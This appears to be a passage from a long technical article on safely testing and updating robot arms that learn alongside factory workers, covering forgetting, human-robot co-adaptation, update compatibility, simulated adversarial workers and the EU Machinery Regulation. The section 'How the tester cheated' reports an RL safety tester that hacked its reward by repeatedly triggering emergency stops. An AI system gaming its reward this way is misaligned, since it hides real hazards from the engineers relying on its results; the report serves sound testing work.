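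The simulated experiments also tested whether the lost skills had disappeared. After learning a new task, π0 needed only 6 to 11 percent of the original training steps to regain its best performance on the old one, while a small model needed 33 to 187 percent. So a poor score on an old task doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost everything it learned about that task. But an arm that drops brackets is still dangerous to a worker, even if it could relearn the task quickly.

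To find where the forgetting occurred in π0, the researchers combined parts of the model from before and after it learned a new task. Using the newer version of the part that processes images and language reduced performance on the old task more than using the newer version of the part that produces movements. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) similarly traces forgetting to weakened connections between vision, language and action. If the arm forgets how to hand over brackets, developers should therefore check whether it still recognises the bracket and the instruction, as well as whether it moves correctly.

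### Does it also adapt to changes nobody tested?

A robot that adapts well to the tested changes can also adapt well to similar new ones. O'Connell and colleagues trained their drone's network in winds of up to 6.1 m/s, and the drone still flew accurately in winds nearly twice as fast. If the arm adapts well to castings of 1, 1.5 and 2 kg, testers can reasonably expect it to cope with 1.7 kg, as long as the shape and friction stay similar.

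The other cases give less reason for confidence. Before the X-15's controller flew, engineers tested the same concept in an F-101 fighter. When they connected the controller to the X-15's control system in a ground simulator, they found new problems because that system had much more mechanical play. The X-15 then completed 64 flights with the controller before the fatal one. If those flights had been independent trials under identical conditions, they would have supported only the claim that fewer than about 5 percent of flights end in disaster. They provided even less evidence about an electrical fault that had not occurred on any of them.

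Before the F-15's networks adapted, small manoeuvres felt almost the same with all three simulated failures. The weights the networks then learned still differed enough that pilot B experienced oscillations with two of the failures but not with the third. One successful adaptation can therefore be poor evidence that another run will succeed, even when the change is nearly the same.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with their replay settings. Settings that worked when all tasks used one arm, or all used two, caused severe forgetting of two-arm tasks when the robot alternated between the two kinds. They discovered this only by testing the mixed sequence. They then had to replay old examples more often and favour those with two arms, which brought average backward transfer across all ten tasks to −2.7.

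Ding and colleagues want benchmarks to report how wide a range of conditions a robot can handle and how it fails at the edge of that range. For the arm, developers could increase the payload in small steps until the arm no longer recovers, then repeat the test with oily parts, with a slower motor, and with both at once. They should also keep some changes secret from the people who tune the learning procedure. An arm that stops at its limit with the casting held securely is much safer than one that keeps adjusting until it swings the casting at the worker.

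Outside the tested range, the arm needs a response that doesn't depend on successful adaptation. A separate monitor could stop the arm and freeze learning when the estimated payload exceeds the heaviest tested part or the movements start to oscillate. A worker with a casting overhead shouldn't have to remember to do this. On the X-15, the pilot had to disengage the adaptive controller manually, and according to the re-analysis, Adams forgot to do so while struggling with several malfunctions at once.

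## How does a robot's learning affect the people and robots it works with?

A worker who takes 400 parts per shift from the arm completes about 8,000 handovers in a month. By then the worker knows how long the arm takes to turn around and starts reaching before it has stopped. If the arm is still learning, it adjusts too, for instance by arriving sooner for someone who reaches early. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation. The earlier tests deliberately excluded it by using a padded mechanical hand, so they can't show its effects.

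A change in either the robot or the worker can disrupt both. If an update makes the arm half a second slower, a worker who reaches at the usual moment will put a hand in the path of a casting that is still moving. If the worker comes back from sick leave with a sore wrist and pulls more gently, the arm will hold on because it has learned to wait for a firm pull, and the worker will have to tug.

The two can also chase each other. Say the worker gets to the meeting point g seconds after the arm. Before the next handover, the arm corrects a share p of this gap and the worker corrects a share q. The next gap is then

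(1 − p − q) × g.

If only the worker or only the arm corrects 90 percent of a one-second gap, a tenth of a second remains at the next handover. If both correct 90 percent, the gap becomes −0.8 seconds, so the arm is now late, and after five handovers they are still a third of a second apart. If the worker corrects 90 percent and the arm only 10 percent, the gap closes completely. Real people don't adjust this regularly, but the example shows why developers can't predict how a pair will behave by testing each partner's learning separately.

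### Who learns, and who doesn't

Developers can separate the two kinds of learning by running the same practice in four ways. The failure rates here are invented:

| Who learns | What happens before the final test | Failed handovers in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing. New volunteers meet the original policy | 12% |
| Only the person | Volunteers practise with the original policy, which stays frozen | 7% |
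| Only the robot | The arm practises with a mechanical hand that replays a recorded worker, then meets new volunteers | 6% |
| Both | Volunteers practise while the arm learns from them | 5% |

Comparing the first row with the second shows how much people can make up for a poor arm, and comparing it with the third shows what the learning procedure achieves without their help. A manufacturer deciding whether to leave learning switched on beside people should compare the fourth row with the second, because the workers will learn either way. In this example, leaving it on gains only 2 percentage points.

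If the two improvements added up, practice together would have removed 5 + 6 = 11 points and left a failure rate of 1 percent. The actual rate is 4 points higher. The partners may have interfered with each other's learning, or both may have learned to correct the same fault, which only one of them needed to correct. The training record can help show which happened, since two partners who keep adjusting to each other's latest change will take turns being late.

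Developers can freeze the robot's policy for the final test, but they can't stop volunteers from learning during it. New volunteers start learning with their first handover, so the test has to be short, perhaps 20 handovers each. Because volunteers keep the habits they form, each of the four conditions needs different people. To see what the person and the robot each learned from practice, developers can also swap partners at the end, pairing practised volunteers with the original policy and new volunteers with the policy that learned from somebody else.

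The experiment needs many volunteers. If their failure rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then by the formula used earlier for seeds, detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions would take about 63 volunteers per condition. Detecting that the two kinds of learning interfere with each other by 5 points would take twice as many per condition, or about 500 across all four. No study described below has close to 500 volunteers, and none runs all four conditions.

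### Swapping roles with the robot

In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tested a method that human teams use, in which colleagues practise each other's jobs. They recruited 36 people at MIT to place screws in three positions for an industrial robot called Abbie to drill. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next. The researchers asked about these preferences in advance and then started the robot with a policy that clearly conflicted with them.

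One group trained by switching roles with a virtual version of the robot. When the person placed screws, the robot updated its estimate of what this person would do next. When the person drilled, the robot treated each drilling action as a sign of what the person wanted and raised the reward for it. The other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a standard form of reinforcement learning with a human teacher. Both groups then did the task with the real robot, which used the policy from its training.

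After role switching, the robot's policy matched 96 percent of the drilling actions that people wanted, compared with 75 percent in the other group. People also trusted the robot more (3.84 against 2.82 on a five-point scale). To measure how smoothly the pairs worked, Nikolaidis and Shah looked only at the 20 participants who preferred to place one screw while the robot drilled another:

| Average time during the task | Switched roles | Rated the robot |
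|---|---|---|
| Both moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

The pairs that had switched roles spent 71 percent more time moving simultaneously, and the people in them waited 29 percent less than those in the group that rated the robot. The paper reports that they waited 41 percent less, but by its own averages, 41 percent is how much longer the group that rated the robot waited.

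Both groups trained with a robot that learned, so the experiment compares two ways of learning together and doesn't show what mutual learning adds. The robot also received better information from the people who took the drill, because they demonstrated what to do, whereas a rating of "bad" only rules something out. The robot might have learned as much from a video of them drilling, even if they had learned nothing about its job.

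Smoother work with an arm that handles castings isn't necessarily safer. Some people in the group that rated the robot stood back while it moved, which affected the average distance between hand and robot. Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that role switching may reduce fear and tension. But a worker who stands closer and moves while the arm is moving has less time to get out of the way when it does something unexpected. Developers should therefore measure distance and contact force as well as waiting time, and shouldn't count growing trust as a success unless the arm's behavior justifies it.

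The study also offers a number for how well the robot can predict its partner. For one situation in which the person may do several things with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty (or entropy) is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If the worker reaches from the left and the right equally often, the uncertainty, H, is 1 bit. If the worker reaches from the left nine times out of ten, H is 0.47 bits. Nikolaidis and Shah averaged H over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, uncertainty fell more with role switching. Within the group that switched roles, it ended at a different level for people who had changed their preference during training. Developers could watch for sudden changes in this number, which may mean that a worker has started doing something differently. However, a low value shows only that the worker is predictable,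 not that the worker is acting safely, since someone who always reaches without looking would also have a low value.

### Should the arm give in?

In that experiment the robot had to find out what the person wanted. Sometimes the person's way is worse, and the robot might do better to keep to its own. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa studied this in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (2017). In one of their tasks, a person and a robot carrying a table through a door have to agree on which way to turn it, and one way works better.

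Their model gives each person an adaptability α, the probability that the person switches to the robot's way after noticing that the two disagree. The robot can't observe α directly, so it starts with its own preference, watches what the person does, and updates its estimate. If the person seems adaptable, the robot keeps to its way until they switch, and otherwise it adopts theirs. A person with α = 0.7 has a 97 percent chance of having switched after three disagreements (1 − 0.3³), compared with 27 percent for a person with α = 0.1.

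Nikolaidis and colleagues found that teams did better with their robot than with one that only adapted to the person, and that people didn't lose trust in it. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of research on people and machines that learn from each other, lists 170 participants for this work.

With this method, the robot deliberately changes people's habits. If the arm teaches workers to take castings from below because its success rate is higher there, that rate won't show that their feet are now under the casting. Developers should therefore record how people's behaviour changes afterwards as carefully as they record the policy's. Because the arm tries hardest to change the habits of people who adapt most easily, developers also need to check that the habits it teaches are safe before any volunteer practises with it.

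### A robot shaped by one player

In the other well-known experiment, a person and a real robot both learned a task from scratch, or nearly so. Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, mounted a tray with a ball on a robot arm. The person tilted the tray along one axis and a policy trained by reinforcement learning tilted it along the other, so neither alone could get the ball through a gap and into a hole. The policy received 10 points when the ball reached the hole and lost a point at every other step.

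Seven people each practised for 80 trials of up to 40 seconds, starting with the same roughly pre-trained policy. The learning procedure updated the policy after every trial. Then the researchers froze all the policies and had each person play ten trials with their own, ten with each of four policies that had learned from other people, and another ten with their own. They didn't tell the players which policy was which. Repeating each player's own policy at the end was a sensible precaution, because the players could still improve during the tests.

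Three of the seven players did consistently well with their own policy and clearly worse with one from a participant in an earlier pilot. Three weaker players did better with the pilot policy than with their own. Shafti and colleagues take this as a sign that each policy had adapted to one particular person.

That may be right for the three good players, but a simpler explanation for the weaker ones is that their own policies had learned little. In the pilot, ten other people trained policies that had no pre-training, then also played with a human expert. Five did about as well with their policy as with the expert, and five did worse. The players who had trouble with their policy had reached the hole at most once in the first 500 steps. The policy received no information about the hole's position until the ball fell in, so it had almost nothing to learn from if the player rarely got the ball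 there.

This would be a problem in a factory, because the arm would learn well from experienced workers and badly from nervous beginners, who most need a reliable partner. Seven people are too few to establish the effect, and Shafti and colleagues had no condition in which only the person or only the robot learned. Developers can easily test for it by training one copy of the arm with skilled volunteers and another with beginners, freezing both policies, and comparing how well beginners work with each.

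### Partners who have never met

Robots that learn together can become dependent on each other in the same way. Suppose two arms have to pass castings between them and could meet at any of eight equally good points. At first they rarely choose the same point. Whenever they do, both get a reward and become more likely to go there again. Before long they always meet at, say, the third point. Only chance in that training run decided which point they settled on, so another pair trained with different seeds might settle on the sixth.

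Each pair might complete 96 percent of its handovers. If developers take one arm from each of two pairs, and the runs settle on all eight points equally often, the two arms will go to the same point one time in eight. Even if the matching pairs work as well as the original ones, average success drops to 12 percent. It drops even though every arm is skilled and none is faulty, because most of the new partners learned to use different points.

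Developers can measure this with a simple difference:

gap = average score with training partners − average score with other partners.

The gap here is 96 − 12 = 84 percentage points. Testers should report both scores and the gap, because two arms that fail 80 percent of the time with every partner also have a gap of zero. Both policies must stay frozen during the measurement, or unfamiliar partners will begin to learn each other's behavior. How quickly they do this with learning switched on is worth measuring separately, as with a heavier payload.

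People form conventions too, and this can make a robot look better than it is. The *Co-GAIL* method trained a policy on recordings of pairs of people playing a maze game, in which one player has to stand on a button to hold a door open for the other. Its developers reported success rates of 85 to 100 percent with people, but only four took part, and they played repeatedly. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports a pilot study of the same policy in which the robot finished the game with only 25 percent of participants. It suggests that the original four may have learned how to play with this particular partner.

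The two figures come from different studies, so the difference between them doesn't cleanly measure the gap, but it shows how easily testing with a few regular partners can hide one. An engineer who has spent six months with the arm will unconsciously reach at the right moment and pull in the right direction, so the arm's success rate with that engineer is a poor guide to how well it will work with a temporary worker on their first morning.

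The researchers in the 2023 study addressed this by explaining the robot's strategy to people between games. They ended with a game against a randomly chosen strategy, with no explanation beforehand. Another approach is to train the arm with many different partners, so that no single convention works with all of them. Either way, developers should keep some partners out of the training, for the same reason they keep some test cases secret. These can be policies trained with other random seeds, people of different heights, and at least a few left-handed people.

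### More accurate, but worse for the team

Workers can get used to how a robot with a frozen policy behaves, until the manufacturer replaces that policy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied the effect of such updates in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), though with advisory software, not robots. In their experiments, people learned from experience when to rely on the software's advice and when to decide for themselves. An update that made the software more accurate overall could still make the team perform worse, because the new version made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

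They proposed a *compatibility score* for updates:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

Suppose the old policy handles 80 percent of cases correctly and the new one 90 percent, and both are right in 72 percent. The score is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. All cases then fall into four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72% | 8% |
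| Old version wrong | 18% | 2% |

The update fixes 18 percent of cases and breaks 8 percent. Suppose the old arm failed only with oily castings, which make up 20 percent of the parts, and the worker had learned to support those with the other hand, so was ready for every failure. The new version fails half as often, but four out of five of its failures happen with clean, dry parts that the worker takes without looking. In a shift of 400 handovers, unexpected failures go from none to 32.

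In this example, a score of 0.9 is close to the lowest possible. If the old version is right in 80 percent of cases and the new one in 90 percent, both must be right in at least 70 percent, which gives a score of 0.875. The highest possible score is 1, when the new version gets everything right that the old one did. A score of 0.9 is what one would expect if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, since both would then be right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of cases, and 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9. Developers should therefore compare the score with its possible range before they treat it as reassuring.

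Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers can train for compatibility by penalizing new mistakes, though this loses some accuracy. For the arm, dropping a casting deserves a far larger penalty than making the worker wait, but the plain score counts both mistakes equally.

The score has a more serious limitation with robots, because it only measures whether each version was right. If both versions complete a handover but the new one lets go half a second earlier, the case counts as fully compatible, even though the worker may drop the part. Developers therefore need to compare release times as well as successes. Volunteers in such a test should have practised with the old version, because newcomers have no habits that the update could disrupt.

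### A simulated worker that looks for trouble

Volunteers generally try to cooperate with the robot arm, and no one may ask them to reach through a gap in the fence to see what happens. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Huck and colleagues have built simulated workers that do such things on purpose. The simulated workers learn, whether or not the robot does. In all four of the group's studies described here, the robots followed ordinary programs and didn't learn.

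Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, began with a model of an industrial robot cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. They planted three flaws in it, such as a missing piece of fence. A simulated worker could walk or turn while bending in different directions, with 30 combinations in all, and each movement lasted a fifth of a second. The search then went like this:

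1. The program chooses a sequence of eight movements, and the simulator shows how the robot and its sensors react.
2. The program scores the result. It gives more points the closer the worker gets to the robot and the faster the robot is moving.
3. It resets the simulation and tries another sequence. It prefers movements that led to danger before, but also tries some that it has rarely used.
4. It stops when the worker touches the moving robot, or after 200 attempts.

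This method is called *Monte Carlo tree search*. Eight movements with 30 options each allow more than 650 billion sequences, which is too many to try. With ten runs for each flaw, purely random movements exposed the hazard in 14 of 30 runs, and two versions of the tree search exposed it in 28 and 29.

The next study, *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021), used a stricter definition of danger. It counted contact as dangerous only if the robot was moving fast enough to exceed the ISO/TS 15066 force limit for the part of the body it touched. The simulated worker could now reach around barriers with a jointed arm. To keep the test fair, people who hadn't developed the method designed six workplaces with one flaw each. The tree search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 runs, and random search missed it in 7.

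One of the six flaws could easily affect the arm at the pump factory. A robot reached out of its cell to fetch a heavy workpiece, and a speed limit was meant to keep any collision harmless. Whoever set the limit forgot the weight of the workpiece, so the robot became dangerous as soon as it picked one up. The tree search found this flaw after 25 attempts on average, compared with 71 for random search.

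The single miss occurred after the simulated worker found a way to collide with the robot just below the force limit. That earned a fairly good score, so the program kept trying similar movements and never discovered the more violent collision nearby.

Workers also skip steps, swap them or do something else in between. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) searched for such mistakes. Their simulated worker's normal routine was to fetch a part, wait for a driverless vehicle to pass, and put the part down in front of a robot. Six steps with four possible actions each give 4,096 sequences, but only 266 make sense, since nobody can put down a part they haven't picked up. The program first tried the sequences closest to the normal routine. For the riskiest of these, it then varied the worker's walking speed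 and where they put the part.

With 500 simulations, the guided search found 34 dangerous sequences on average, and random search found 27. With 300 simulations, the two methods were about equal (16.9 and 17.2). The guided search still had an advantage, because its dangerous sequences were on average 2.6 errors away from the normal routine, compared with 3.0 for random search, and a worker is presumably more likely to make two or three mistakes than four. The gain is modest and suggests that guidance helps mainly when there is enough computing time to follow up what the search has found.

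### How the tester cheated

A tester that learns from a reward can hack that reward, just as a robot can. This happened when Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tested a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. The robot's controller predicted where people would walk and steered around them, and a laser scanner stopped the robot if somebody came too close. The tester, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, controlled a simulated worker's walking speed and direction and was supposed to cause collisions.

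The worker's reward at each step depended on the current danger. A collision earned between 100 and 200 points and ended the attempt. While the robot was moving nearby, the worker earned e^(−d) points per step, where d is the distance in metres. At half a metre this is 0.61 points, so 165 such steps earn as much as the mildest collision, ignoring the method's discount on later rewards.

The simulated worker learned to collect small rewards by walking up to the robot until the scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepping back so that the robot restarted, and repeating this until time ran out. In some runs this stalled the simulation completely. Ending an attempt when the worker lingered in the scanner's field helped but didn't solve the problem.

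The researchers then rewarded the worker once, at the end, for the single most dangerous moment, instead of adding up the danger at every step. They found no more reward hacking after that, and the average computing time fell by 19 to 61 percent, depending on the situation.

The improved tester caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage was much smaller in finding different types of collision, which matters more to someone fixing the robot. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into up to nine types, using features such as direction and speed. In nine test situations, the improved tester found more types than random movement in four, the same number in four, and fewer in one. A hundred collisions of the same type may all have one cause, so the number of collisions is a poor measure of how thoroughly a robot has been tested.

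If a tester's reward hacking goes unnoticed, it can also make an unsafe robot seem safe. A tester that spends all its time triggering the scanner reports few collisions, even if the robot could cause them. As with ordinary tests, developers can check for this by planting flaws in the robot and seeing whether the tester finds them.

All of this also applies to an arm that learns, as long as every attempt starts from the same checkpoint with learning off. The search assumes that the robot reacts the same way each time the simulated worker repeats a movement. If learning stayed on, the arm would also learn from thousands of encounters with somebody who lunges at it, and might become too cautious to hand anything to an ordinary worker. When an update changes the policy, the dangerous sequences from the last search are good test cases, but developers also need to run a new search.

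### An hour in the laboratory and a year at the bench

The 80 practice trials in the ball game lasted at most 53 minutes, which is long enough to show that people and policies adjust to each other but too short to show how a worker's attention changes over time. If the arm is dangerously late once in 2,000 handovers, a volunteer who does 80 has a 4 percent chance of experiencing it. A worker who does 8,000 a month will experience it about four times a month, and may by then have stopped watching the arm. People in a laboratory also know that someone is observing them, and they have no production target to meet.

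The research as a whole has the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues searched for papers published before January 2024 and kept about 80 (their count varies between 77 and 82). Fifteen had fewer than ten participants, and 23 gave no number of participants, partly because some are purely theoretical. Kumar and colleagues judged that only eight had a substantial sample. Most of the work took place in laboratories, and the reviewers call for longer studies. One of the few exceptions on their list followed families with a small social robot at home for a month, but such a robot doesn't carry castings that could fall on someone.

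Simulated workers have a different limitation. In the first two Karlsruhe studies, each one was reset after 1.6 seconds, or eight movements of a fifth of a second, so it couldn't form habits or get bored. Researchers can use such a worker to find out what could physically happen in a workplace, such as whether a hand can reach the gripper before the arm has stopped. They can't use it to find out how often a real worker would reach in that early, or whether three months of punctual handovers would make this more likely. Huck and colleagues stress that the search can find hazards but can't prove that none are left, and that a person has to judge whether each one is realistic.

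A good result from a short study justifies letting the next volunteers practise for longer, but it doesn't justify assuming that the partnership will stay safe. A bad result deserves much more weight. If volunteers stop looking at the robot arm within an hour, we have little reason to expect them to pay more attention after a year.

Developers can narrow the gap by continuing to measure after the arm starts work with a frozen policy. For example, once a month the arm could pause for half a second before handing over a light bracket at reduced speed, while a camera records whether the worker was looking and where the worker's hand was. The workers would know to expect these pauses but not when. Because the policy stays the same, any change between months comes from the worker or from wear in the machine, and a test with the mechanical hand can rule out wear. The developers can then give the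 simulated worker the recorded habits, such as reaching early without looking, and let it search for accidents that those habits make possible.

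## When should learning stop, and what must be tested again after an update?

Suppose a hundred arms run a frozen policy, and each does 8,000 handovers a month. Customers report that the arms drop one oily casting in every 10,000 handovers, which makes 80 dropped castings a month until the manufacturer replaces the policy. But if it rushes out a new policy that drops one in 2,000, the number rises to 400. The manufacturer has to decide whether the arms may learn after release, and how much testing each change needs.

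### Four views on when to stop

The most cautious answer is to stop the learning before release and leave the policy unchanged. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took this approach in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers only models that developers have frozen by the time of approval. The best argument for it is that people then use the same machine that testers examined, so every further hour of safe operation adds to the evidence. The drawback is that the arm can't learn to handle the new parts and gloves that keep arriving at the factory.

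Some safety engineers don't think freezing is enough. *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (Beckers, 2025), an article in the German accident insurers' journal, argues that classical methods can't rigorously prove an AI system safe, because tiny changes in conditions can alter its decisions and nobody can test every situation. Beckers recommends using AI for now only as an assistance function, added to safety functions that already reduce the risk sufficiently without it. For example, a learned camera system could slow the arm when the worker looks away, while a separate distance sensor still stops it if the worker gets too close.

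Other developers retrain in batches. Physical Intelligence did this with π*0.6 (2025), a vision-language-action model that learns from its own work. Robots attempt a task, and people correct some of their mistakes and mark which attempts succeeded. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing, and the developers use its estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected. They then retrain the policy with these labels as an extra input, and run it with the input set to "better". The company reported that on some of its hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

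Learning in batches lets the robot benefit from experience while still giving testers a fixed version to examine. But a halved failure rate can still be far too high for work beside people, and a robot that gets twice as much done may be moving faster near their hands. Physical Intelligence starts each round from the same general model rather than the latest policy. This prevents errors from building up over many rounds, but it means that two successive versions can differ by more than what the robot learned from the newest recordings.

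A third group would let the robot learn in operation, within limits assessed beforehand. The European Union's Machinery Regulation leaves room for this by requiring manufacturers to consider the hazards they can foresee from how a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The advantage is speed, since an arm with a worn gripper can adjust the same afternoon. If a safety filter enforces the limits whatever the policy commands, no update can breach them. However, the limits cover only the hazards that somebody thought of, so an arm could stay within its speed and force limits and still drop a casting over someone's foot.

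This works best when very little can change. Suppose the learning procedure may adjust only the arm's estimate of the payload, between 0 and 3 kg. Developers can test the arm at 100-gram intervals, which takes 31 settings, but they can't cover the possible settings of a network with millions of parameters this way.

In 2007, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed doing part of the certification in operation, which he called *just-in-time certification*. Eder and colleagues explain that if a machine's behaviour were fixed, assessors would compare it with a list of safety requirements. If a computer can make that comparison, it can also do so later, once the machine has settled on a behaviour. Engineers write the requirements in a mathematical form and derive from them a monitor that checks what the machine is doing and blocks violations. The computer then has to check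 only the behaviour the machine has adopted, not the huge number it might have adopted.

If a worker teaches the arm to hand over gaskets, a program could check the new movement against the rules for speed and distance and generate a monitor for the task before letting the arm start. Eder and colleagues also suggest building the requirements into the learning, so that it can produce only acceptable results. They present these methods as a complement to conventional certification and report no test of them on a robot.

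The approach depends on requirements that a computer can check. "Stay below 0.25 m/s near a hand" is easy to write in that form. "Don't let go until the worker is ready" is harder, because the arm can only infer readiness from sensor readings. The monitor also needs a safe alternative to any action it blocks. Stopping is fine when the arm is holding a gasket, but may not be when it is holding a heavy casting overhead.

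Batch retraining seems the best choice for the arm's policy, with learning in operation limited to a few quantities such as the payload estimate. Freezing the policy permanently would leave known faults in place, and just-in-time certification can check only the aspects of a good handover that engineers can specify.

### Releasing a new policy

Before testing an update, developers should record the training data, the reward, the code, the seed and the starting checkpoint. They should also write down what they expect the update to change, for instance that the arm will drop fewer oily castings but move at the same speed near the hand. Then, if the arm also moves faster, they will recognise that this was unexpected. The record will probably omit changes that nobody regards as part of the update, such as a new camera driver or a different brand of glove.

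Next the developers freeze the new policy and rerun the old tests, including those for parts the update didn't target, because learning new skills can make a policy lose old ones (catastrophic forgetting). The old tests don't measure new kinds of behaviour, and some of them may have been used in training. Sometimes a test fails only because the arm now does a task in a different but acceptable way. The developers may be right to want to change the test, but someone who didn't train the policy should decide and record the reason.

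They also add tests based on failures in the field. One dropped casting should lead to a set of cases that vary the amount of oil, the weight and the hand position. Some of these can go into training while the rest stay secret. This step misses every failure that isn't in the log. If a worker catches a slipping casting, for example, the arm probably records a successful handover.

Then they run the old and new versions on the same cases, which tells them more than comparing two success rates. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 30. Whether this is an improvement depends on how far the failures overlap:

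| | Both fail | Only the old version fails | Only the new version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little overlap | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Much overlap | 28 | 12 | 2 |

Cases that both versions pass or both fail say nothing about which is better, so a standard method called *McNemar's test* ignores them. Let b be the number of cases that only the old version fails, and c the number that only the new one fails. If the versions were equally good, each of these b + c cases would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

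p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = 0 to the smaller of b and c,

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the cases. With little overlap p is about 10 percent, so the improvement could easily be luck. With much overlap it is about 1 percent.

On a real robot, the same policy can pass a case in the morning and fail it in the afternoon, so developers should run the old version twice to see how many disagreements arise without any update. Like the compatibility score, McNemar's test counts all failures equally, however severe. Developers should therefore watch every case that only the new version fails, since one of them may involve a serious injury such as a crushed finger.

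After that, the manufacturer can install the new policy on a few arms. Five arms that each do 400 handovers a day complete 20,000 in ten working days. A fault that appears once in 10,000 handovers still has a 14 percent chance of not appearing during those ten days. For a fault that appears once in 100,000, the chance is 82 percent. Trial sites also tend to be unusual, because the customers who volunteer often have experienced staff and tidy benches. The manufacturer should include at least one site with new workers and dirty parts.

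Finally, the manufacturer needs a way to return to the old policy after an update. It keeps the old policy on every arm, tests the switch back before the release, and decides in advance what will trigger it, such as two dropped castings in a week. Switching back also restores the old policy's faults, and the old policy may not fit a workplace that has changed. It also surprises workers who have got used to the new timing, so they need a warning before both the update and any switch back.

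### Which tests to repeat

Running every test after every change is safe but slow. Running only the tests that seem related to the change is risky, because retraining can affect any part of the policy. A reasonable minimum for the arm might look like this:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The policy, after retraining on new recordings | All handover tests, speed and force near the hand, and a short trial with volunteers who are used to the old version |
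| The reward or the learning procedure | The same, with policies from several seeds, starting again in the simulator |
| The safety filter or its distance sensor | Stopping time and distance, then the handovers, because the policy learned with the old filter |
| The camera or the gripper, with the same policy | All handover tests, because the policy may have learned to compensate for faults in the old part |
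| The parts, the gloves or the lighting | Handovers under the new conditions, first with nobody in reach |
| A value that the arm may adjust by itself | Nothing, as long as the value stays within the tested range |

The two rows about equipment and surroundings are easy to overlook because neither change alters the policy file. A test procedure that starts only when the software changes would not run in either case.

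The manufacturer saves the most work by keeping evidence for the safety filter separate from evidence for the policy. If the filter's software, sensor and brakes stay the same, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the policy, the manufacturer can reuse its stopping-test results each time it retrains the policy. It still has to check that the arm's speeds and payloads under the new policy stay within the range for which those tests are valid.

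### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary from the European Parliament, lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Two of the six involve learning. One covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with a built-in system of this kind, and the outside body has to assess only that system.

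Using machine learning therefore doesn't by itself put the arm in these categories. If a conventional distance sensor and brake protect the worker, no learned part ensures a safety function, however complicated the handover policy is. A neural network that detects the worker and triggers the stop may need outside assessment.

Other rules apply whoever does the assessment. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III deals with control systems, and several of its requirements matter for the arm:

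- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase", if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour that can work with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
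- Nothing that a machine is holding may fall or be ejected.

One sentence on the learning phase in the European Union's text leaves unclear whether "generated by the machinery" refers to the rules or to the changes. A second version a few lines later has an extra comma, which makes it fairly clear that the ban concerns changes made by the machine or its operators.

The section allows learning but forbids changes that could be dangerous. So a manufacturer that wants its arm to keep learning at the bench would have to show that no change the learning procedure can make leads to a hazard. Testing can't show this for a large network, so the manufacturer has to base its argument on parts that the learning can't alter. A speed limit isn't enough because of the rule about falling objects, so the arm also needs something like the fixed rule that keeps the gripper closed until the worker pulls. Even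 that can't prevent every drop, but Annex III accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective fully. The manufacturer then has to come as close as possible.

The regulation also defines a *substantial modification* to a machine already on the market. It is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Monthly retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start doesn't meet this definition, even if one of the updates makes the arm more dangerous. The manufacturer still has some responsibility for such an update, because it has to include foreseeable changes in the original risk assessment. Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers at the firm Osborne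 Clarke, likewise tell manufacturers in their presentation *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* to consider planned updates at the design stage. But the definition doesn't help an engineer decide which tests to run after an update.

Its rules on records are more practical. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to that software. It must also log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep the record for five years after the upload. For the arm, the log would have to include the filter but not necessarily the policy, so a careful manufacturer would log both.

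Controlled learning mostly takes place before these requirements apply. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, although an ordinary production arm in a laboratory may not qualify.

### Does a frozen policy count as self-evolving?

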